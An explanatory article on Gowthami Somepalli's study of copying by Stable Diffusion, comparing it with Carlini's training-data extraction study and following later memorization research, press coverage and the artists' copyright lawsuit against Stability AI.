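# Gowthami Somepalli's research on copying by image generators, and its use in copyright and training-data debates

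## What did Somepalli's study find about image generators copying their training data?

As a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, Gowthami Somepalli led an early study of whether AI image generators copy their training images. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (December 2022), she, Singla and three other colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion, a popular generator, sometimes produces pictures containing objects or backgrounds that also appear in its training images. They gave the model 9,000 captions, and about 170 of the resulting pictures, or 1.88 percent, scored above 0.5 on a scale of similarity to some training image. They could not detect copying in typical pictures from the model.

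### Diffusion models, LAION and copyright

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, developers add random noise to a captioned picture and have a neural network estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. They repeat this with a huge number of pictures and noise levels, each time adjusting the network's weights (the numbers inside it) to improve its estimates slightly. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove some of it at each step, guided by the user's caption, or prompt. Training doesn't require storing any picture in the network, but the network can still learn one well enough to redraw it.

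The training pictures came from LAION, a public collection of links to billions of web images, with their captions. It is too large for people to check by hand, so the ownership of most of the pictures is unknown. Somepalli's team examined Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its developers first trained it on more than 2 billion LAION images, then on 600 million that a filter had selected for visual quality.

Under American law, a copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy and adapt the work. To win an infringement case, the owner must show that the defendant actually copied the work (two photographers who independently take the same picture do not infringe) and that the result is substantially similar to the parts of the work that the law protects. Copying part of a work can be enough. A defendant may argue that the copying was fair use, which courts decide by weighing the purpose of the use, the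 nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original.

Copying can happen when developers gather and process an image generator's training pictures, and again when the model produces an output. *Talkin Bout AI Generation* (2025), a law-journal article, points out that whether an output is fair use can depend on how the developers assembled the training data. Copyright protects particular works, but others are mostly free to imitate an artist's general style. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, by Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues, including the law professor Robert Brauneis, describes style copying as a threat to artists that current law does not protect against.

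### What counts as replication

Researchers use "memorization" in several senses, and Somepalli and colleagues note that the field has never agreed on one. They studied what they called replication, which a viewer can check by eye. A generated image replicates training content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image. They disregard small differences like those introduced when developers flip or crop pictures during training. Replication concerns only a model's outputs, and they point out that a model might have memorized a picture, in the sense that an expert could reconstruct it, yet never produce it by accident.

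Somepalli's team defined copying at the level of objects because they expected intellectual property disputes to be about objects. The definition covers more than copies of whole images, so a new scene with one piece of furniture copied from a stock photograph qualifies. They excluded style, arguing that judgments of it are highly subjective, that it is not usually a matter of infringement, and that many images, such as an ordinary unfiltered photograph, have no well-defined style.

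Some of the paper's examples are looser matches than the word "identically" suggests. Somepalli and her co-authors also describe "reconstructive memory", where a generated object is recognisably the same as one in a training image but doesn't match it pixel for pixel. They concede that how much similarity should count as copying is subjective, and that some of their cases fall into a gray area.

### How the team searched for copies

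Nobody can look through millions of images for each generated picture, so the team needed software to propose matches. Such software uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. It then compares two images by taking the inner product of their vectors, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. But a network that gives similar vectors to any two photographs of dogs is of little use for finding out whether one photograph is a copy of the other.

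Somepalli's team tested ten networks on ten datasets. Five were existing collections for image search: buildings in Oxford, buildings in Paris, toys and irregularly shaped products, bird species, and a general mixture. No labelled collection fitted their definition of replication, so they made five more. For one, they pasted a random square of one photograph into another. For two others, they kept a patch or a triangular half of a photograph and used a diffusion model to fill in the rest. For the last two, they cut out an object or a background, flipped, blurred or recoloured it, and pasted it into a different picture.

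No network was best on every dataset. The networks DINO and Swin Transformer tied for the best average rank, just ahead of SSCD, which was built specifically to detect copies. SSCD was the strongest on the artificial datasets, but even it had real trouble with objects that had been moved and altered. On the two cut-and-paste sets, which come closest to the definition of replication, its mean average precision (a measure of how near the top of the search results the true matches come) was 67 and 66 out of 100. DINO scored 46 and 45, and most of the other networks did considerably worse.

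DINO owed its result partly to a scoring method that the authors call the split-product. They explain the need for it with an example. Suppose that a generated picture takes a car from one training image and a tree from another, unrelated image. A good detector should report a small distance $d$ between the generated picture and each of the two sources. But ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality:

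$$d(\text{car}, \text{tree}) \le d(\text{generated}, \text{car}) + d(\text{generated}, \text{tree})$$

If a generated image is close to both the car picture and the tree picture, the distance between those two pictures must also be small, so the detector counts them as similar although they share nothing. The split-product avoids this by cutting each feature vector into chunks, computing the inner product for each pair of corresponding chunks, and keeping only the highest. One chunk can then match the car and another the tree, and the two source pictures can stay far apart.

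The paper's best-known number, the 1.88 percent for Stable Diffusion, comes from SSCD with ordinary inner products rather than the split-product. In the version published in 2023 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues say that DINO was slightly better at finding copies, but that they chose SSCD because it was much faster to run over 12 million images. The car-and-tree problem therefore still applies in principle to the 1.88 percent, although SSCD's results on the cut-and-paste tests suggest it handled partial copies better than the rival networks.

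### Small training sets and ImageNet

Before turning to Stable Diffusion, the team studied models whose whole training set they could search. They trained diffusion models on 300 and on 3,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and used a model that other developers had trained on the full collection of about 30,000. They generated 10,000 faces with each model and found the closest training image to each face. As a baseline, they measured how similar the training photographs were to each other, since two portraits can look alike without either being a copy.

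Most faces generated by the model trained on 300 images were extremely close to a training photograph. The model trained on 3,000 images also produced blatant copies, but infrequently. The model trained on the full collection generated faces that were, on average, no closer to the training photographs than those photographs were to one another. Its closest matches were very similar to training photographs but not the same. Models trained on 100, 1,083 and 8,189 pictures of flowers showed a similar pattern, and the one trained on 1,083 already produced small variations of its own.

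Other people had trained the full-collection model, so it differed in more than the amount of data. Later work still supports the pattern. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on subsets of a standard collection of tiny photographs and took 500 outputs from each. With 100 training images, 483 of the 500 outputs were copies. With 500 images the count was 103, with 1,000 it was 2 in one run and 6 in another, and from 2,000 images upward it was zero. They trained all of these models for the same number of steps, so each image in a smaller set was repeated more often. When they trained a 1,000-image model three times as long, the count rose to 24.

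Somepalli's team next tested a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into categories such as "peacock" and "sea lion". They picked 100 categories at random, generated 1,000 pictures in each, and found no significant copying. They checked the pictures with the highest similarity scores by hand and judged them very similar to training images but never exact copies. The top scores came from theater curtains, peacocks and bananas. Categories whose training pictures already resembled each other tended to score higher, so some of the similarity is probably because things like theater curtains look much alike.

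From these results one might have expected a model trained on billions of pictures to copy even less.

### Stable Diffusion

For the main experiment, the team drew 9,000 captions at random from a subset of LAION containing 12 million images that had scored high on the quality filter. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one picture per caption, with no selection by hand, and searched the same 12 million images for each picture's closest match. About 170 pictures had a match scoring above 0.5.

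Somepalli's team found several kinds of copying. The caption "Hill Country Castle by R Del Angel" produced a picture whose background and one object matched a LAION image advertising a portrait of the golfer Ben Hogan, with only the painting changed. In other cases the model reused only a background. Certain phrases seemed to trigger copying. When the team added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to descriptions of unrelated pictures, the same sofa from LAION appeared about 20 percent of the time. They also took a prompt naming Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa* and removed words until little more than "painting" and "wave" was left, and every picture still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's. When a prompt named a famous painting and its artist, the model often reproduced the painting, with varying accuracy, and sometimes only its style.

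None of the 9,000 outputs matched the image whose caption the team had used. The copied content came instead from other pictures, whose captions might be very different. This is one of the main differences from the study that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published eight weeks later, in which they tried to recover particular training images, whereas Somepalli's team chose captions at random and examined the results.

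Somepalli's team could only guess why a model trained on so much data copied when the ImageNet model did not. They suspected a combination of text prompts, images repeated many times in LAION, and training long enough to overfit some of the data.

### What 1.88 percent measures

The figure is the share of outputs whose best match scored above 0.5. Somepalli and colleagues report a significant amount of copying above that threshold but do not say how many of the 170 pictures were copies, and some probably were not. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, a follow-up by Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), shows that SSCD gave high scores to some false matches for a later version of Stable Diffusion, mostly pictures with simple textures or a strong resemblance in style. Some pictures that scored below 0.5 may also be copies. The follow-up summarizes the earlier result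 as 0.5 to 2 percent of generated images being partial copies of training data, which is a firmer claim than the original experiment supports.

The figure also does not count infringements. Hokusai's wave and Munch's *The Scream*, both of which the model reproduced, are out of copyright. For a protected work, a court would still have to consider substantial similarity and fair use, and a score from a copy-detection network does not settle either question.

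With 9,000 captions, sampling error is a minor problem, and the usual margin of error puts the share above 0.5 between roughly 1.6 and 2.2 percent. The threshold is a bigger problem. *SolidMark* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate memorization, argues that a single cut-off hides how the scores are distributed. Majhi and Bagchi object that a rate based on a threshold comes with no estimate of how often pictures that are not copies would pass it. They compared scores with those of matched control images instead. On 61 images that a benchmark lists as memorized by Stable Diffusion 1.4, their test confirmed 36 while keeping expected false discoveries to 5 percent. This result can't be used to correct the 1.88 percent figure, since the benchmark uses prompts already known to trigger copying, but it suggests that the choice of method can change such a figure considerably.

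Somepalli and colleagues argue that their figure is too low. They searched less than 0.6 percent of the training data, so they would have missed any picture copied from the rest. *The Scream*, for example, is in the 600 million images used for the later stage of training but not in the 12 million they searched. They also think it very likely that their detector missed copies within those 12 million, and its scores on the cut-and-paste tests support this.

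The figure may also be too high as a guide to everyday use. The captions came from LAION and contain phrases that the model has learned to associate with particular images. Somepalli's team acknowledges this, but points out that experienced users also put such phrases in their prompts and that no standard sample of "typical" captions exists. The captions also came from the same subset that the team then searched, which may have made matches easier to find there than elsewhere in LAION.

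The follow-up paper offers some evidence on how much the captions matter. The team gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 100,000 prompts written by real users and compared the results with about 400 million training images. About 1,200 pictures, or 1.2 percent, scored above 0.5. This rate was lower than in the first study, even though the search covered more than thirty times as many training images, which fits the idea that LAION captions push the number up. But the follow-up tested a different model, whose developers had removed many duplicate images from the training data, so comparing the two percentages does not isolate the effect of the captions. I would conclude only that around one or two percent of images scored above the threshold for these two models.

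### What the authors said about law and ethics

In the abstract of their December 2022 paper, Somepalli and her co-authors report that Stable Diffusion and some of the other models "blatantly copy" from their training data. On the law, they say only that replication has implications for the ethical and legal use of these models and for giving credit to artists and photographers. They say replication may be acceptable, desirable or fair use in some situations and "stealing" in others. They call the ethical boundaries unclear and say they chose to report their results and let readers judge for themselves, since people have different interests in generative AI.

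The study's conclusion changed slightly between versions. In December 2022, Somepalli and colleagues wrote that copies occur often enough that their presence "cannot be safely ignored". In the CVPR version, they stated more plainly that most outputs of large models contain no copied content, then replaced the earlier wording with "a non-trivial amount of copying".

Somepalli and colleagues also took the work to an audience of lawyers. The first Generative AI and Law workshop met in Honolulu on 29 and 30 July 2023, alongside the machine-learning conference ICML, according to GenLaw's *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*. A short version of the study was one of five papers in ICML's *Spotlight Presentations (5 Papers)* (2023). In it, Somepalli and colleagues (2023) dropped the experiments on faces, flowers and ImageNet but kept those on Stable Diffusion and the passage leaving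 conclusions to the reader. The follow-up paper is more definite. Its broader impact statement describes text-to-image models as prone to violating intellectual property rights and harming artists, even when users do not know it.

Five people made those statements jointly, and Somepalli has said less under her own name. The abstract of her Google talk of 9 August 2023, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, covers how to detect replication, what causes it and how to reduce it, but contains no opinion on copyright. In her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Failure Modes of Deep Learning Models*, Somepalli (2024) writes that training on copyrighted material could lead to outputs that infringe intellectual property rights. She thinks this blurs the line between inspiration and infringement and creates "a legal gray area" that needs further study.

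## How does it differ from Carlini's "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models"?

Somepalli's team prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with random captions. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, and his colleagues instead picked the training images that the same model was most likely to have memorized and tried to make it reproduce them almost exactly. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes et al., January 2023) reports that they recovered 107 images this way.

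### How the extraction worked

Carlini's team expected the model to memorize images that appeared many times in its training set, so they first looked for duplicates. They put the set at 160 million images, far fewer than the 2 billion that Somepalli's team gives. That was still too many to compare every pair pixel by pixel, so they compared feature vectors from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and treated images with very similar vectors as near-duplicates. They kept the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images.

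Carlini's team generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all, starting from different random noise each time. They made this about ten times faster by having the software remove the noise in fewer, larger steps, which lowered picture quality.

They then looked for likely copies without using the training images. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, even with the same caption, so if the pictures are nearly identical, the model has probably memorized something. The team flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 pictures all closely matched one another. Ordinary pixel comparison raised false alarms, for instance when pictures shared a gray background, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures by the pair of tiles that differed most. Two pictures then counted as close only if they were fairly close everywhere.

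Only then did they compare the flagged pictures with the training images, using the ordinary pixel distance:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the color values at the same position in the two images, and $d$ is the number of values. Identical images have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 1. A training image counted as extracted if a generated picture came within 0.15 of it. For scale, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The paper's opening example, a generated portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, was 0.031 from her Wikipedia photograph.

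This definition excludes a lot that people might call copying. Given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", Stable Diffusion produced an entirely recognizable picture of Obama, but it was more than 0.3 away from every training image, so it did not count. Carlini and colleagues call their definition intentionally conservative and note that such pictures could still harm someone's privacy. *NAMESAKES* (2026) addresses that problem with a method for telling whether a generated face shows a memorized identity or an invented one.

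### What the team extracted

The strict definition gave 94 images. The team also checked the 1,000 most promising pictures by eye and found 13 more near-copies, for a total of 107. The often-quoted total of 109 comes from an addition error in the January preprint (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which lists the same team in a different order. The published version corrects the error, but later papers still get the number wrong. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) repeats 109. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) gives 50, which is the number of images Carlini's method could identify before its first false identification.

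Photographs of a recognizable person made up 58 percent of the extracted images. Another 17 percent showed products for sale and 14 percent were logos or posters, so few could have been art. About 35 percent carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, although this partly reflects how the team chose its targets.

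The team also tested Imagen, a larger image generator that Google had not released, and extracted 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images. Carlini and colleagues say that this rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but they compare Imagen's top 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion's top 350,000, and the top 1,000 should be easier to extract. Their test of unusual images gives better evidence that Imagen memorizes more. They tried to extract the training images that were least like their neighbors in the collection, 500 from Imagen and 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. They recovered three from Imagen and none from Stable Diffusion. None of the three had a duplicate, so a model can memorize an image that appears only once, although duplication makes memorization more likely.

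For a more controlled experiment, the team trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny photographs. They generated about a million pictures and compared them with the training images. They counted a picture as a copy if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the 50 nearest ones. A fixed distance cutoff failed because any two pictures of blue sky are close to each other. The team found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5 percent of the collection. After removing 5,275 near-duplicates and training again, they still found copies of 986, according to the preprint.

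The paper's abstract mentions "over a thousand training examples from state-of-the-art models". Nearly all of those came from the small CIFAR-10 models, while Stable Diffusion and Imagen together account for 133.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

People who want a single number for how often Stable Diffusion copies can get three very different ones from the two studies.

| Count | Out of | Share | What it measures |
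|---|---|---|---|
| About 170 pictures scoring above 0.5 | 9,000 generated pictures | 1.88% | How often a random LAION caption gives a picture that closely resembles some image in the part of LAION searched |
| 107 training images | 350,000 targeted images | 0.03% | How many heavily duplicated images the team could recover from their captions in 500 tries each |
| 107 training images | 175 million generated pictures | 0.00006% | How many different images the search yielded for each picture generated |

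Using 109 instead of 107 leaves the last two percentages the same after rounding.

The smallest figure divides the number of copied training images by the number of outputs. It isn't the chance that an output is a copy, because each of those training images came out many times. The team required at least 10 near-identical pictures per caption, so the 107 images represent at least about 1,070 copied pictures, or 0.0006 percent of all outputs. If all 500 pictures from each of those captions were copies, the share would be 0.03 percent. Captions that produced a copy fewer than 10 times in 500 would add to either figure. The published ratio also depends on how many pictures the team generated. If they had generated 1,000 per caption and found the same 107 images, the ratio would have halved even though the model was the same.

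Somepalli's 1.88 percent and Carlini's 0.03 percent measure different things, so they don't show that Somepalli's team found sixty times as much copying. If a model put the same sofa into one picture in fifty, each time in a different room, Somepalli's method would give a rate of up to 2 percent and Carlini's would give zero. If a model reproduced 107 training images perfectly, but only when given their exact captions, Carlini's team would get the result they published, while Somepalli's test of 9,000 random captions would probably find none of them.

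The number of copied images found depends on the counting rule, even when the images and the model stay the same. Majhi and Bagchi first confirmed copying for 36 of the 61 benchmark images, then for 46 when they switched to a statistic that picks up occasional as well as typical copying.

The two studies agree where they can be compared. Somepalli's team used 9,000 captions and found no generated picture that matched the image its caption came from. Fewer than three matches would be expected even if those captions had been memorized as often as the ones Carlini's team targeted, and every picture from a memorized caption had been a copy.

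### Art, privacy and the "style copying" remark

The designs differ because the teams had different concerns. Somepalli's team cared about credit for artists and photographers, for whom a copied sofa or background could matter as much as a copied photograph, so they accepted a match with any image in their search set. Carlini's team wrote mainly about privacy. Companies were already claiming that diffusion models could protect sensitive data by replacing real images with synthetic ones, and the team wanted to know whether a model trained on, say, medical scans might reveal a patient's scan. It makes sense, then, to study the worst case, in which someone already knows the caption and tries repeatedly to recover one particular image. The team also discusses copyright, but says the attack is mainly a way to measure leakage.

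Carlini and colleagues write that Somepalli's team focused mainly on "semantic similarity" between generated and training images, "i.e., 'style copying'". This conflicts with the object-level definition that Somepalli's team used, which leaves style out. Carlini and colleagues also say that their own notion of memorization is more restrictive, which is right, since a single copied object would not meet their pixel test.

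The remark has some basis. Somepalli's team accepted some looser matches, and they say that when prompts named a painting and its artist, style copying remained common even when the model copied less of the content. But these prompts, which covered about 20 artists, were separate from the 9,000 captions used for the 1.88 percent figure. Later researchers have also used the same score to identify exact copies. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, require an SSCD score of at least 0.5 for all ten of a caption's test pictures before adding the caption to their list of memorized prompts, and describe 0.5 as the strictest threshold in earlier work. Carlini's team kept the "style copying" label in both the preprint and the published version, so readers who know Somepalli's study only through theirs will get the wrong idea of it.

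### Cheaper searches and partial copies

Later work extracted training images with much less computation and found more of the partial copying that Somepalli's team had described. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, noticed that memorized pictures are recognizable after one denoising step, while others are still blurry. Webster first ran the network once on each of 2 million captions, then took the 30,000 best candidates, made four one-step pictures from each and checked whether the same edges kept appearing. This second stage takes 4 runs of the network per caption, while Carlini's method takes at least 8,000, assuming 16 steps for each of its 500 pictures. Webster therefore estimates a 2,000-fold reduction in computation.

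Webster also found "template verbatims", in which the model copies most of an image but varies one part. A typical source is a furniture advertisement that appears online in many versions, each with a different carpet. Somepalli's castle example, in which only the painting changed, appears to be another case. Carlini's test can miss such copies because the varying part increases the pixel distance. Software for removing duplicates can miss the source images for much the same reason.

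In Stable Diffusion 1, Webster counted 71 exact copies of the image that went with the caption, 37 exact copies of some other image, and 45 templates. In Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data, Webster found 21 templates. Webster writes that this model produced no exact copies, but the results table lists 4. Webster also obtained 2 exact copies and 15 templates from DeepFloyd IF, and 2 exact copies and 8 templates from the commercial generator Midjourney v4. Webster tested these two models only on prompts that had already looked promising on Stable Diffusion 1, and used only about 100 of them for Midjourney, so the counts don't measure how much either model copies overall. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) makes a related criticism, that current detection methods find whole-image copies but do not measure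 copying in small regions.

Sharma and Martiniani found a way to recover memorized images without captions or access to the training data. Their method, cyclic denoising, starts from any picture or pure noise, adds a controlled amount of noise, has the model remove it, and repeats this up to 10,000 times. Small amounts of noise lead to blank or striped images, larger amounts to logos and "image unavailable" placeholders, and still larger amounts to product photographs and furnished rooms. Stable Diffusion 1.4 sometimes stayed on one such image for thousands of cycles. In its follow-up paper, Somepalli's team had identified two of the rooms as copied.

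Sharma and Martiniani also tried prompts. After they removed the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", four of five runs kept her photograph for another 1,000 cycles. "Abbey Road album cover" produced only a rough version of the scene, which disappeared within a few cycles. This supports the distinction Carlini's team drew with the Obama picture between a memorized image and a recognizable subject. Sharma and Martiniani argue that ordinary sampling may substantially underestimate memorization, but they have not measured what fraction of the memorized images their method finds. The method also requires control over the denoising process, which most commercial services don't give their users.

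### Few measurements of newer models

Most of this research still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Kim and No write that the newer Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX "have not yet been systematically examined for memorization". They report that exact copying largely disappears in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and attribute this to a change in how the software pads short prompts. Version 1.4 repeats the end-of-text marker, often more than 30 times, and they say the model comes to rely on it too heavily. But the developers had also removed duplicates from the training data by then, so the change in padding may not be the only cause.

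Other recent results are hard to turn into rates. *Safer Prompts* (2025) comes closest to repeating Somepalli's design, with 5,000 LAION captions on Stable Diffusion 2 and a similarity cut-off of 0.85. Its later image counts imply that 67 captions, or 1.3 percent, met the cut-off, but this can't be compared directly with Somepalli's 1.88 percent because the cut-offs differ. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses 10 images that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorized, but doesn't estimate how common such images are.

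The largest recent count of extracted training images comes from a different kind of generator, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes text. Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted 698 images from one such model, VAR-d30, but only 36 and 5 from two others, RAR-XXL and MAR-H. All three were trained on ImageNet, and the team gave them part of each training image to complete. Carlini's team extracted 107 images from Stable Diffusion but gave it only captions, so the higher count for VAR-d30 does not show that it memorized more.

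## How did journalists and lawsuits use the two studies?

Journalists reported on both studies, but the lawyers in the best-known lawsuit relied on Carlini's. The artists who sued Stability AI, the company that released Stable Diffusion, quoted his team's paper at length in November 2023 but left Somepalli's out of their account of how image generators store and copy pictures. In August 2024 a federal judge let their copyright claims go ahead, partly because of the academic research they cited, but he has not decided whether the artists interpreted that research correctly.

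### Press coverage

The Decoder, a news site about AI, mostly stayed close to Somepalli's paper. It reported that models trained on fewer pictures copied more, and that the team had searched only a small part of Stable Diffusion's training data. It described the main result as about two in 100 pictures being "very similar" to a training image, which is a reasonable description of a similarity score above 0.5. Somepalli's team had written that copies were too common to be "safely ignored", but The Decoder's closing summary went further and said the existence of copying "cannot be denied".

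*Image Generators Copy Training Data*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names Somepalli and uses her team's definition of copying. Its writer explains that the team looked for copies ranging "from entire images to isolated objects", with minor variations.

Carlini's study got blunter headlines. Vice's *AI Spits Out Exact Copies of Training Images, Real People, Logos* uses "exact" in the title but "nearly-identical" in the first paragraph. "Nearly-identical" is correct, because Carlini's team accepted small differences between a training image and its copy. MIT Technology Review's *AI models spit out photos of real people and copyrighted images* also refers to "exact copies". The difference between exact and nearly identical copies later helped defeat one of the artists' legal claims.

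Reporters were less reliable on what the models had copied. MIT Technology Review wrote that the research showed models could reproduce medical images and copyrighted work by artists. But the images that Carlini's team extracted were mostly photographs of people, products and logos, and the team discussed medical scans as a risk for models trained on them. Vice wrote that the team had extracted more than a thousand training examples, including film stills, press photos and company logos, but nearly all of the thousand were tiny photographs from CIFAR-10. The paper's abstract is easy to misread this way, and the Vice article later gives the more useful figure of over a hundred near-identical images.

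News coverage could also give readers very different ideas of how common copying is. Gizmodo's *Researchers Prove AI Art Generators Can Simply Copy Existing Images* gave a rate of 0.03 percent, based on the number of captions Carlini's team tried. MIT Technology Review quoted Ryan Webster, who later extended the work, as saying that one in a million images were copies. The Decoder's *AI image models generate duplicates from training material* reported 103 copies among 175 million pictures, although Carlini's team never gave 103 as its total. Neither of the last two figures is the chance that a given picture is a copy.

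Florian Tramèr, one of Carlini's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that he hoped nobody would find one in a million reassuring: "The fact that they're bigger than zero is what matters." His view makes sense for privacy, because a single leaked medical record does harm.

Gizmodo also wrote that copying "will get worse the bigger these systems become". The researchers it interviewed were more cautious. Eric Wallace, another co-author, said the risk could "potentially" be much higher in a larger model. The team had some evidence for this from Imagen but had not tested how copying changes as the same kind of image generator gets larger.

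Of these four articles on Carlini's study, only The Decoder's mentions Somepalli's December 2022 study, and it doesn't name her. MIT Technology Review cites Webster's opinion that Carlini's team was the first to prove that these models memorize training images. That is defensible if memorization means near-exact copies of whole pictures, but readers would not learn that Somepalli's team had already found copied objects and backgrounds in the same model. Wallace told Vice that earlier work had dealt with "indirect copying or style copying". If he meant Somepalli's paper, he was repeating his own team's misleading description of it.

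### The artists' first complaint

On 13 January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. DeviantArt, an online art community, had begun offering its members DreamUp, an image generator built on Stable Diffusion. Somepalli's paper had come out about a month before the lawsuit, and Carlini's appeared two weeks after it.

To explain the technology in the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Complaint* (2023), the artists' lawyers cited three papers by the researchers who had developed diffusion models, and a survey of LAION images by the writer Andy Baio. They did not use Somepalli's paper for this purpose. They built what became known as the compressed copies theory from the sources they cited.

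The lawyers say a diffusion model adds noise to a training image in steps, records what each step does, and then stores the steps needed to turn noise back into that image. They compare the result to a JPEG, which takes up less space than the original photograph because it leaves out unimportant detail. They describe the finished model as much like "a directory on your computer of billions of JPEG image files". In their account, the software responds to a prompt by blending several of these stored images, so they call it a "21st-century collage tool". They conclude that every output is a derivative work, a work based on an existing one, which generally requires the copyright owner's permission.

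Training actually adjusts one shared set of weights and does not save a separate series of steps for each picture. The lawyers concede that an output is unlikely to be "a close match for any specific image in the training data", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the software can produce a copy of any training image at any time.

Somepalli's paper contained examples of close matches from Stable Diffusion, which would have let them concede less. But her team found no detectable copying in typical pictures, which would have hurt them because the collage theory requires copying in every picture.

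The theory matters because it could make companies liable for models they didn't train. Stability AI had trained a model on the artists' pictures, but DeviantArt had only put a finished model on its website. If the model weights are themselves a copy of the pictures, distributing or hosting them might infringe copyright, even if no output resembles an artist's work.

Judge William Orrick dismissed the theory in October 2023, along with most of the case. He kept only the claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by copying pictures to train Stable Diffusion. He let the artists try again, but said they had to define "compressed copies" and give plausible facts to support the idea. If they meant instead that Stable Diffusion contains mathematical methods for reconstructing the pictures, they had to say so and support that. He later quoted these instructions in the U.S. District Court for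 the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024).

### The amended complaint

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm filed its second attempt, the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), on 29 November. Seven more artists joined the case, and Runway, which had trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, became a defendant. The description of how a diffusion model stores its training images is almost unchanged, but the lawyers added statements by Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, to support it. In one, he claimed that 100,000 gigabytes of pictures had gone into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate any of those".

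They also cited recent research, giving the most space to Carlini's paper, followed by a study of artistic style by Stephen Casper and colleagues. They cited Webster's paper more briefly, along with one by Yaodong Yu and colleagues that compares diffusion models to data compression. Somepalli's paper does not appear in the two sections on how the models work and what they store.

The lawyers reproduce several of the training images that Carlini's team extracted, next to the copies. These are good evidence that Stable Diffusion 1.4 memorized some pictures, but the lawyers repeatedly claim more than that. They write that Carlini found the storage of copies to be "pervasive in large diffusion models". They added the words about storing copies before the quotation, and they insert "stored copies" in brackets later in the same quotation and in another. They quote his team as saying that it "remains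 open" whether large models create new images or only copy and blend old ones. Ten paragraphs later, they cite the same paper to support "a stronger inference" that the models merely copy and blend.

The plaintiffs go furthest beyond the evidence in their claim against DeviantArt, which used version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. They allege that this version could reproduce protected parts of all their registered works in the LAION-5B collection. One of their two reasons is that Carlini's team had recovered training images from it. The team tried 350,000 of the most-duplicated images and recovered 107.

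The lawyers' argument is stronger when they point out how strict Carlini's definition was. They allege that a test for "substantially similar" pictures would have found many more, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. Somepalli's team had published a looser test of the same model almost a year earlier. That test is more relevant to this point than Carlini's study, though it doesn't settle the legal question. The lawyers instead cite Webster, who had found further copies, including partial ones, in several models.

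The study by Casper and colleagues concerns the imitation of artists' styles. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for artwork by each of 70 artists, then used another network to identify the artist from the picture. It was right 81 percent of the time. A model can imitate a recognizable style without copying any particular picture, but the complaint presents this result as another effect of storing copies of protected work.

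### The August 2024 ruling

In March 2024 the artists' lawyers restated the theory in legal terms, arguing in the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant Runway AI, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Stable Diffusion 1.5 is itself either a copy of the artists' works or a derivative work. Runway replied that the artists had not identified any outputs substantially similar to their own pictures.

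This time Orrick let the copyright claims against all four companies proceed. He noted that the theory depends on whether the artists' works are "contained, in some manner, in Stable Diffusion as distributed and operated". He wrote that the claim can survive at this stage even if the model holds them as mathematical representations. Copyright law already treats a film as the same work whether it is on videotape or disc. He pointed to Mostaque's comments, the pictures Runway's product made when given the artists' names, and papers indicating that Stable Diffusion can closely reproduce some training images.

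Orrick did not decide how Stable Diffusion works. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide only whether they could plausibly support the claim. Stability AI maintained that any reproduction of training images was a glitch, while the artists said it was by design. Orrick left that dispute for later, when both sides would have evidence. He also said he did not need to rule separately on the theory that the model is a copy, because Runway had not challenged the claim about training.

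Runway asked Orrick to take judicial notice of the full contents of three academic articles that the artists had cited, which would have let him consider them without the usual proof. Runway hoped to show that the articles did not support the artists' case. Orrick refused because the two sides disagreed about what the articles meant, and he would not settle a factual dispute at that stage. The artists' descriptions of the research therefore went forward without being checked against the papers.

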